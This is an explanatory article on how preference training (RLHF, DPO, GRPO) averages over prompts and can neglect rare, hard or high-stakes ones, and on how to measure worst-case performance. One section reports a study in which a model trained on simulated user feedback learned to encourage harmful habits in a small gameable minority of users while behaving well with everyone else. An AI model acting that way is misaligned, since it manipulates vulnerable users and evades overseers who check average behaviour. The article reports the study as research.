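# Protecting alignment on rare and hard prompts in preference training

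## How preference training averages over prompts

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and usually after instruction tuning, where it learns to answer questions by imitating sample answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first version of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as now one stage among several, and writes that leading developers also put a lot of computing power into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

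The standard methods of preference training all optimize average performance over a collection of prompts. That average can rise while responses to some prompts get worse. Whether this matters depends on which prompts they are and what a bad response to them would do.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference training uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one of which a labeller (a person or another model) has marked as better. We write $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one. Labellers often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

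It therefore makes sense to treat a preference as a matter of probability. The usual way to do so is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that also serves to rank chess players from the results of their games. It supposes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

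Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

A reward model is a language model with its output replaced by a single number, the score. Developers fit it by making the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

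The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expectation, in practice the mean over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and this is the first step that averages over prompts. Each pair counts once, so a prompt with many pairs has more influence than a prompt with few. OpenAI's labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so they grouped the pairs from each prompt and divided the loss by their number. As Lambert points out, this also stops prompts with many responses from dominating. It balances individual prompts, but a kind of prompt that is rare in the dataset still has little weight. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so all other languages together had less than 4% of the weight.

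The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only in this way predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. The ambiguity is harmless when the objective is an average over prompts, since no policy can change the added constants. But it makes scores hard to compare between prompts. A mean score of 3 on tax questions and 1 on questions about chest pain doesn't prove that the model handles tax better.

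### From the reward model to the policy

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. RLHF adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

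The inner expectation runs over the responses the policy might give to one prompt, and the outer one runs over prompts. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of preference training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards odd responses on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. The penalty is also inside the outer expectation, so if training on common prompts moves the policy far from the reference model on a rare kind of prompt, the penalty for that change is weighted by how often such prompts occur and is therefore small.

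This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy for a given prompt depends on that prompt's own scores and not at all on how common the prompt is. So a perfectly flexible policy, trained to the end, would face no trade-off between prompts. A real policy uses one set of parameters for all of them and stops short of the optimum, which is why an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another.

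Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the score in terms of the policy, $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Write $s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the policy's implicit score for a response. The loss then has the same form as the reward model's, with implicit scores in place of $r$:

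$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The DPO loss falls as the policy raises the winning response's probability, relative to the reference model, more than the losing response's. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that developers still use it widely because it is simple.

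The DPO loss is the same mean over pairs as before, but its gradient gives more weight to pairs the policy finds harder. Each pair's weight is $\sigma$ applied to the loser's implicit score minus the winner's. A pair that the policy orders wrongly by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 of a pair it orders correctly by the same margin. If a dataset has 49 of these correctly ordered pairs for every wrongly ordered one, their combined weight is 5.8, compared with 0.88 for the wrongly ordered pair. The correctly ordered pairs can therefore still dominate the update where the two groups push the parameters in opposite directions.

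Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For each prompt the policy writes a batch of $G$ responses (64 in that work), and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Each response then receives an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, subject to a KL penalty. If 2 responses out of 8 are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only 1 is right, it gets about +2.6. Lambert discusses this as a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail, though he adds that the second sort may be the hardest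 prompts and worth the emphasis. When all 8 fail alike, there is nothing to learn from. The comparison never leaves the prompt, so the advantages contain no record that the policy does worse on one prompt than on another, and the objective then averages over prompts like the rest.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the same abbreviation, GRPO, for an unrelated method in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They called its version for the DPO loss GR-DPO.

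### What the average objective weighs

Suppose that the training prompts fall into kinds, or groups, and that group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of them and has a mean loss of $\mathcal{L}_g$. Then every loss above comes to

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_g p_g\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

The average objective, also known as empirical risk minimization, weights each group by its share of the data. Ramesh and colleagues warn that training this way might overlook minority groups. They mainly mean groups of people with different opinions, but note that the groups could also be topics, or helpful and harmful requests.

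Preference training weights each kind of prompt by its share of the training data, which may differ from its share of what users send later. A kind of prompt with 2% of the training weight may make up 10% of the traffic. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) starts from the observation that performance deteriorates when the prompts a model receives differ significantly from those it trained on.

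### Rare, hard and high-stakes prompts

People who worry about averages often use "edge cases" or "the tail" to cover three properties that can occur separately.

A prompt is rare if its kind makes up a small share of the training or deployment prompts. For example, few users ask how many flats there are in the key of B-flat major, though any competent model knows that the answer is two, and a mistake would hurt nobody.

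A prompt is hard if the current model often responds badly to it or ranks the possible responses wrongly. For example, a request for an original birthday card joke is hard for a model whose jokes are usually unfunny, even though such requests are common and a dull joke does no harm. Hardness depends on both the prompt and the model, so a prompt can stop being hard after the next round of training.

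A prompt is high-stakes if a bad response does serious harm. For example, "How many paracetamol tablets can an adult take in a day?" is an everyday question with a well-known answer that a good model nearly always gets right, but a wrong number could cause liver failure.

An example with all three properties is a message in Tigrinya from a parent who says a child has swallowed a farm chemical, uses a local name for the chemical, and asks whether to make the child vomit.

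In the average objective, rarity directly lowers a prompt's weight, while hardness raises it somewhat, through the gradient of the DPO loss or the standard deviation in GRPO. Stakes have no effect, because a preference label records only which response was better, not how bad the other one was. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to give the reward model some of this information by using a margin that grew with the strength of the labeller's preference. Lambert writes that they dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Preference strength is only a rough proxy for stakes, since a labeller can strongly prefer one joke to another.

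### Ten thousand prompts

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts, of which 9,800 are ordinary and 200 are hard, and then applies a training update.

| Prompts | Number | Success before | Success after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 95% | 96% | 490 | 392 |
| Hard | 200 | 60% | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 94.3% | 94.9% | 570 | 512 |

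Failures on the hard prompts rose by half. A developer who looked only at the average in the bottom row would still see a modest improvement, with success up by about 0.6 points and 58 fewer failures, and no reason to hold the update back. The one-point gain on ordinary prompts added 98 successes, so success on the hard prompts could have dropped from 60% to 11% before the average stopped improving.

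The update removes 98 ordinary failures and adds 40 hard ones, so it is still worth making if a hard failure is less than about two and a half times as bad as an ordinary one. The developer should probably accept it if the 200 prompts are requests for jokes, but not if they are about poisonings, where the harm from 40 more failures would far outweigh the benefit of 98 slightly better emails. The average objective ignores this difference because it weights every failure the same.

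The InstructGPT results show something like this blind spot. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also marked whether each output had specific problems, such as giving harmful advice or encouraging violence or self-harm. Apart from a few common faults, such as failing to follow the instruction, these problems were too rare for the team to find statistically significant differences between the models. So although the overall preference was clear, the evaluation could not settle whether InstructGPT was better or worse than GPT-3 on some of the highest-stakes prompts.

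### The developer's choices

A developer who sees the problem in the middle row of the table has to decide how to respond, starting with what to measure. The table has that row only because someone sorted the prompts and counted the hard ones separately. Sorting them differently might have revealed a different problem or none.

Developers also have to choose which prompts to protect. Selecting them only for being rare or hard can direct effort to low-stakes prompts, such as rare questions about key signatures or hard requests for jokes. The case for protection is strongest where the stakes are high, but people have to judge the stakes themselves because they can't be derived from a training loss.

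The developer can also change the objective, either by adjusting the weights in the average or by replacing the average with another goal. Group distributionally robust optimization, for example, minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest. Any such change takes weight away from the 9,800 ordinary prompts, and the users who send them may notice a difference.

The developer can instead keep the objective and change the data, for example by hard-example mining, which means searching for prompts the model gets wrong and training on them more. New pairs help only if their labels prefer the better response. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI's labellers prioritized helpfulness to the user while producing InstructGPT's training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Adding more pairs for such requests, labelled by the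 training rule, would have further trained the model to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

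## Why rare and hard prompts can be left behind, and why they may not be

Protecting alignment on some prompts weakens it somewhat on others, so a developer needs to know how likely rare and hard prompts are to be neglected without protection. Several features of preference training make it more likely to neglect rare prompts, hard prompts or both. Other features reduce that risk, and for some models and prompts they may reduce it enough that no special protection is needed.

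### A small share of the gradient

Training moves the model's parameters in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Since the average objective is $\sum_g p_g\mathcal{L}_g$, its gradient is $\sum_g p_g\nabla\mathcal{L}_g$, and a group with 2% of the data contributes its own gradient multiplied by 0.02. Call the rare group $r$ and all the common prompts $c$. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the rare group's loss by about

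$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_r\approx-\eta\big(p_r\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\|^2+p_c\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_c\big)$$

The $p_r$ term is what the group gains from its own examples, and it always helps. The $p_c$ term is the side effect of training on the common prompts. Suppose the two gradients have the same length and the rare group has 2% of the data. If the gradients are slightly aligned, with a cosine of 0.1, the group gains nearly five times as much from the common prompts as from its own. If the cosine is −0.1, the common prompts cause a loss of that size, and the group's own examples offset only about a fifth of it. So what happens to a rare group depends mostly on whether what the model learns from the common prompts is useful to it.

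### Prompts that give no signal

In GRPO, a group's share of the gradient can fall below its share of the data, because some prompts contribute nothing. If all 8 responses to a prompt fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is 0 (0 − 0 if they fail, 1 − 1 if they succeed). The standard deviation in the denominator is also 0, and standard GRPO sets the advantages to 0 to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the objective then has no gradient, leaving only the KL penalty.

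Short of these extremes, the signal is fairly strong. If a fraction $q$ of the responses succeed, the average size of the advantages is $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 1 when half succeed and still 0.66 when 1 in 8 does. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) uses this relation to bound the size of the gradient. A single success among 8 responses therefore gives a hard prompt two thirds of the maximum signal, and no success gives it none. Which of these happens is partly luck:

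| Chance that a response succeeds | Chance that all 8 fail | Chance that all 64 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | about 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

The same figures apply when failures, rather than successes, are rare. If a model gives a harmful response to some prompt one time in a hundred, 92% of its batches of 8 will contain no harmful response to learn from.

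A prompt gives no training signal when all its responses get the same reward. This happens mainly with pass-or-fail rewards, because scores from a reward model are seldom exactly equal. But if eight bad responses score between −3.1 and −3.0, dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into advantages as large as those from widely spread scores. The prompt then gives a training signal, but much of it may be noise in the reward model.

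In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that some tasks have many more silent prompts than others. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and a pattern-completion task called ARC. ARC had a much higher rate of silent prompts than the logic puzzles, so it had less influence on training than its weight was meant to give it. This distortion can be large. For example, if two tasks each have half of the prompts, and 70% of the first task's prompts are silent compared with 10% of the second's, the first task supplies only a quarter of the non-silent prompts.

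Their remedy keeps drawing prompts until the informative ones match the intended shares. Together with weights that favoured lagging tasks, it raised accuracy on the worst of nine puzzle tasks by 16 points compared with ordinary GRPO. A remedy that takes less compute can be worse for the hardest prompts. *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes dynamic sampling, which draws a larger pool of prompts and discards those whose responses all received the same reward. Each update becomes more informative, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded prompts.

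The underlying problem is older than GRPO, and it doesn't require the rewards to be exactly equal. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt $x$

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\big(\mathrm{std}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward on the prompt, $L$ is the length of the response, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. As the spread of rewards shrinks to zero, so does the gradient, even if the expected reward is very low. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards responses that score above the policy's average reward. When nearly all the responses the policy is likely to generate are equally bad, it almost never generates the ones that score above average, so they contribute very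 little to the gradient.

Razin and colleagues then trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread. On one of these, NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the initial spread of a prompt's rewards correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed its mean reward. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample answers, the correlation was 0.05.

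To rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning had just not sampled the good responses, the team built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on the inputs with little spread, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly.

On NarrativeQA, raising the learning rate and making the sampling more random did not help, but supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the mean training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. A shorter round of fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs was enough to reach 96% of the higher reward. The models were small, and no rewards were learned from human feedback. Still, the result suggests that a few demonstrations of good responses could make reinforcement learning work on prompts where it had stalled.

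*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the signal may vanish entirely on difficult harmful prompts, leaving the policy with no clear direction towards safer behaviour. A model that always complies with some kind of harmful request would go on complying, because its samples would never include a refusal for training to reinforce.

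### One KL penalty for every prompt

When a prompt gives no reward signal, the model's updates come mainly from the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this in GRPO training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. On a problem the model always gets wrong, the penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model that fails.

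The penalty may also be too strong for a hard prompt that does have a signal. Its weight $\beta$ is the same for every prompt, but some prompts need a much bigger change than others. As the previous section showed, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose every good response scores $\Delta$ higher than every bad one. Then

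$$\text{odds of a good response}=e^{\Delta/\beta}\times\text{odds under the reference model}$$

With $\Delta/\beta=3$, the odds of a good response rise about twentyfold. If the reference model responds well 60% of the time, the best policy does so 97% of the time. If the reference model responds well 1% of the time, the best policy does so only 17% of the time. To reach 97% on that prompt, the developer would have to cut $\beta$ to three eighths of its value, which would loosen the penalty on all the other prompts.

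How much this matters depends on the training method. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty in its objective. There is also a case for keeping the penalty strong on rare prompts, because it stops the policy from optimizing for responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Such mistakes may be most common where the reward model had the least training data.

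### Reward models with little practice

If few of a reward model's training comparisons are about poisoning, its scores on poisoning prompts depend on what it learned from other subjects. The policy trains on those scores as if they were as reliable as the rest.

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, hypothesizes how this happens inside the model. A circuit is a set of neurons that together carry out a function. Liu had earlier reported that language models process rare words with specialized, scattered sets of neurons. Liu supposes that reward models likewise have circuits for rare kinds of preference, and that these circuits give overconfident and inconsistent scores because they have had little training. The policy could then learn to exploit these errors.

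The article also states a bound on the reward model's error on rare cases. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rare training examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Liu proposes looking for circuits that are more active on rare inputs, altering their activity to check that they affect the score, and then generating extra training data for the weak ones. The article is a position paper with no experiments, and it gives no proof of the bound.

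Some measurements suggest that reward models generalize badly. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote prompts for which exactly one of several candidate responses was appropriate, and added two paraphrases of each prompt. The best of the 24 reward models they tested picked the right response with an accuracy of only 49.27%. But the benchmark varies what users want and doesn't compare common requests with rare ones, so it can't show whether a shortage of training examples caused the low accuracy.

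### How DPO shifts weight to unlearned pairs

The DPO loss partly corrects for the neglect of rare and hard prompts. As the previous section showed, its gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin (the winner's implicit score minus the loser's), so pairs that the policy has already learned count for less.

At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so all implicit scores are 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. This includes pairs where the model strongly favours the worse response, because the implicit score only measures change from the reference model. The weights separate as training goes on. Suppose the common pairs move to larger and larger margins while a rare 2% of pairs stay at 0:

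| Margin on the common pairs | Weight of each common pair | Rare pairs' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 80% |

Training does eventually focus on the rare pairs, but this happens late, and a developer who stops early may stop before then. The correction is also limited because no weight can exceed 1, so even the most badly misranked pair counts for at most twice as much as it did at the start.

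Extra weight doesn't guarantee learning, either. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divides UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by how far apart a language model rated the two responses. On pairs with close ratings, training was slower and the policy separated the winner from the loser less clearly. But close ratings suggest that the two responses are about equally good, whereas a rare pair may have an obvious winner that the policy hasn't yet learned to prefer. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures difficulty by the implicit scores of an already trained policy, and proposes training on small-margin pairs because they are the most informative.

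### Large models

A larger model has more capacity to learn different behaviour for different prompts, and in this respect it is closer to the perfectly flexible policy, which faces no trade-off between them. Liu, Liang and colleagues measured the share of mathematics prompts in their training data on which all of a model's sampled responses were correct. After reinforcement learning, the share was 8.7% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 21.3% for one with 7 billion and 74.8% for one with 32 billion. A large enough model may leave few prompts behind simply because it fails on few of them.

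Some of these successes were fragile. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, which makes responses more random, reduced the largest model's share to 34.8%. The counts also come from training prompts, and a model can memorize the right responses to a few rare prompts without learning how to respond to new ones of the same kind.

There is less evidence on the role of model capability in preference training. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on the hardest quarter of prompts helped models less than training on the same number of easier ones, and suggests that this gap may close for sufficiently capable models. Leaving out the hardest quarter slightly improved results on AlpacaEval 2, but that is a general benchmark, so it doesn't show how the models did on the hard prompts themselves.

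### Skill that carries over from easy examples

Hard prompts may also benefit from training on easy ones. This can happen when the gradients from common prompts have a positive cosine with the gradients from the rest, so updates that improve the common prompts also tend to improve the others.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave the idea strong early support. They tested language models, mainly Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. Their measure was the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples could provide:

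$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on the hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100% on questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge. It dropped when the training examples were far easier than the test questions. On college-level science and mathematics questions, for example, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. If so, they would help little with a rare subject that pretraining barely covered.

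Later tests are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, poorly predict how hard a question is for a language model. They used the results of thousands of models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, divided each dataset into ten levels, and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The gains shrank as the test level got further from the training level, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

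The two studies disagree less than it seems, because they measured different things. A recovery of 100% means that easy examples worked as well as hard ones, which is possible even if neither helped much. Kordi and colleagues measured the gain itself. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, and the training method may affect the result. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones of the same type. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems, and GRPO did best.

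All of these tests used tasks with known right answers. Scores on science questions can't show whether a model that has learned to refuse common harmful requests will also handle unusual ones well.

### Training that found the small group

In one set of experiments, a model trained to maximize average feedback learned to treat a small group of users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users brought problems such as gambling or drinking to the chatbot as if it were a therapist. Most of them rewarded sound advice. A minority, called "gameable", gave better feedback when the chatbot encouraged the habit, and their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users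 were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

So a policy can learn separate behaviour for one user in fifty. The problem here was that the reward favoured bad responses to this group, so giving the group more weight would probably have made things worse.

The training procedure helped the model find gameable users. In each round, the team collected 160 conversations and trained only on the 10 that scored highest, as positive examples, and the 10 that scored lowest. Because 2% of users were gameable, about 3 of the 160 conversations would have involved them. If those 3 were among the 10 that scored highest, they made up 30% of the positive examples.

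The model didn't need an obvious cue either. In one variation, half of the users were gameable, and the only clue was that their profiles said they liked red, while the others' said they liked blue. The model learned to identify the gameable users faster than it had with the hints about gullibility. In another variation, the opening messages contained no clue, so the model could tell users apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

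Williams and colleagues also tried adding general safety data, up to 75% of the training mix. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though models scored better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The result suggests that good behaviour may not spread from common safety examples to unusual cases, although here the users' feedback rewarded the harmful behaviour. All the users were simulated, so the experiments show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in real products.

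*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a follow-up, instead uses GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt rather than picking out the highest-scoring conversations from the whole pool. It argues that training can then reinforce only what the model already does fairly consistently, so the model's earlier safety training can act as a filter. Whether safety training reduced or increased harmful behaviour still depended on the design of the environment. If the model never writes a certain kind of response, GRPO can't reinforce it. This protects users from new harmful behaviour, but it also keeps responses to hard prompts from improving, which is the silent-prompt problem.

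### When to expect neglect

A developer can check for most of these conditions before choosing a training method. Sampling 64 responses to each prompt of concern shows whether the rewards vary. If all 64 fail, the model probably needs demonstrations for that prompt before reinforcement learning can help much. Training a copy of the model on the common prompts alone shows whether performance on the rare ones improves, worsens or stays the same. The developer can also count how many of the reward model's training comparisons resemble the prompts of concern, and have people check some of its scores.

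The request for an original birthday card joke is hard but common. The average objective may well be enough for it, because it has plenty of training pairs, some of the model's jokes will be better than others, and learning to write a good joke for one birthday should help with the next.

The Tigrinya message about a child who has swallowed a farm chemical is in a much worse position. The reward model's training data may include no similar comparisons, and the policy may rarely produce a good response. Training on common prompts might even reinforce the wrong habit, if users with everyday questions prefer a confident answer to being told to call a doctor. A larger model could help, since it may be better at Tigrinya and toxicology, but it would still be trained with a reward model that can't reliably identify a good response.

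The question about paracetamol tablets is neither rare nor hard. Suppose the model gives a dangerous number once in a thousand responses. With 8 samples per prompt, GRPO will sample the mistake about once every 125 visits to the question. In DPO, a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin gets almost no weight. Training now does little to correct the mistake, and if a million people ask the question, about a thousand will get the dangerous answer.

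## Measuring performance on the worst prompts

To find out whether a model does worse on some prompts than on others, a developer chooses groups of prompts, collects enough prompts in each group, samples several responses to every prompt, and reports results for the worst group and the worst prompts alongside the average. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to find the rare prompts and to tell a real weakness from bad luck in a small sample.

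### Choosing groups and finding prompts

The developer should choose groups based on the harms they want to prevent. Subject and language are natural ways to sort prompts, since a model may know less about poisons than about recipes, and less Tigrinya than English. The groups shouldn't be too broad. If "medical questions" covers both vitamins and poisonings, good advice about vitamins can offset bad advice about poisons in the group's score. Fixing the groups before looking at any scores is also safer, because someone who sorts the same results in enough different ways will eventually find a subset that looks bad by chance.

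Collecting enough prompts from rare groups is hard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and collecting 300 of these would require sampling about three million messages.

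A classifier can search for such messages, but most of the messages it flags will be false alarms. Suppose 100 in a million messages show signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 real cases and 9,999 false ones, so people would have to read about a hundred flagged messages to find each real case. OpenAI describes this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The cases a classifier misses may also be the subtle ones that the model handles badly.

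The alternative is to build a test set from difficult cases. OpenAI did this too, with more than 1,000 conversations in each of the three areas, chosen because they were likely to draw a bad response. A set like this provides many informative tests for little effort, but its failure rate is far higher than in ordinary use, so a developer who wants to measure both rates needs two test sets.

### The scores for one small test

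Suppose a developer tests a model on ten prompts in three groups, samples ten responses to each, and repeats the test after a training update.

| Group | Prompt | Good responses before | Good responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Rewrite an email | 10 | 10 |
| Everyday | Summarize a news story | 10 | 10 |
| Everyday | Flats in B-flat major | 10 | 10 |
| Everyday | Convert a recipe | 9 | 9 |
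| Everyday | Original birthday card joke | 1 | 6 |
| Medicines | Daily limit for paracetamol | 10 | 10 |
| Medicines | What to do about a missed dose | 9 | 9 |
| Medicines | Taking two medicines together | 8 | 8 |
| Emergencies in Tigrinya | Child swallowed a farm chemical | 6 | 5 |
| Emergencies in Tigrinya | Snake bite | 7 | 5 |

Four metrics summarize these results in different ways:

| Metric | Before | After |
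|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 82% |
| Worst-group score | 65% | 50% |
| CVaR, worst 20% of prompts | 35% | 50% |
| Prompts with ten good responses out of ten | 40% | 40% |

The worst-group score is the mean score of the lowest-scoring group, here the emergencies in Tigrinya. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean score over a chosen fraction of cases, taken from the lowest-scoring. With ten prompts, the worst 20% are the two with the lowest scores. Before the update, these were the joke at 10% and the farm chemical at 60%, so the CVaR was 35%.

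CVaR comes from finance, where it usually describes losses, so the formal definition uses failure rates. If $f(x)$ is the failure rate on prompt $x$ and $\alpha$ is the chosen fraction, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(f(x)-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best value of $t$ is the failure rate at the edge of the worst fraction. Before the update, this is 0.4, the failure rate on the farm chemical prompt. Only the joke prompt has a higher failure rate, by 0.5, which averages to 0.05 over the ten prompts. The formula gives $0.4+5\times0.05=0.65$, a failure rate of 65%, which matches the success rate of 35%. The formula also works when the fraction is not a whole number of prompts, and a developer can train a model to minimize its value.

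The update improved both the average and the CVaR because the model got better at jokes, even though its advice in emergencies got worse. CVaR can capture hard prompts that nobody has put in a group, but it counts a bad joke the same as bad advice about poison. The worst-group score can separate prompts by stakes, but averaging within a group can hide a hard prompt. Before the update, the everyday group scored 80% even though the model nearly always failed on one of its prompts. Computing CVaR only within the high-stakes groups is one way to combine the strengths of both measures. Over the five medical prompts, the score for the worst 40% fell from 65% to 50% after the update.

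The last metric in the table is the strictest, and it depends heavily on the number of responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a version of it for attacks on the model's safeguards, where the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all $n$ attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would pass 90% of the time with 10 attempts and 37% with 100.

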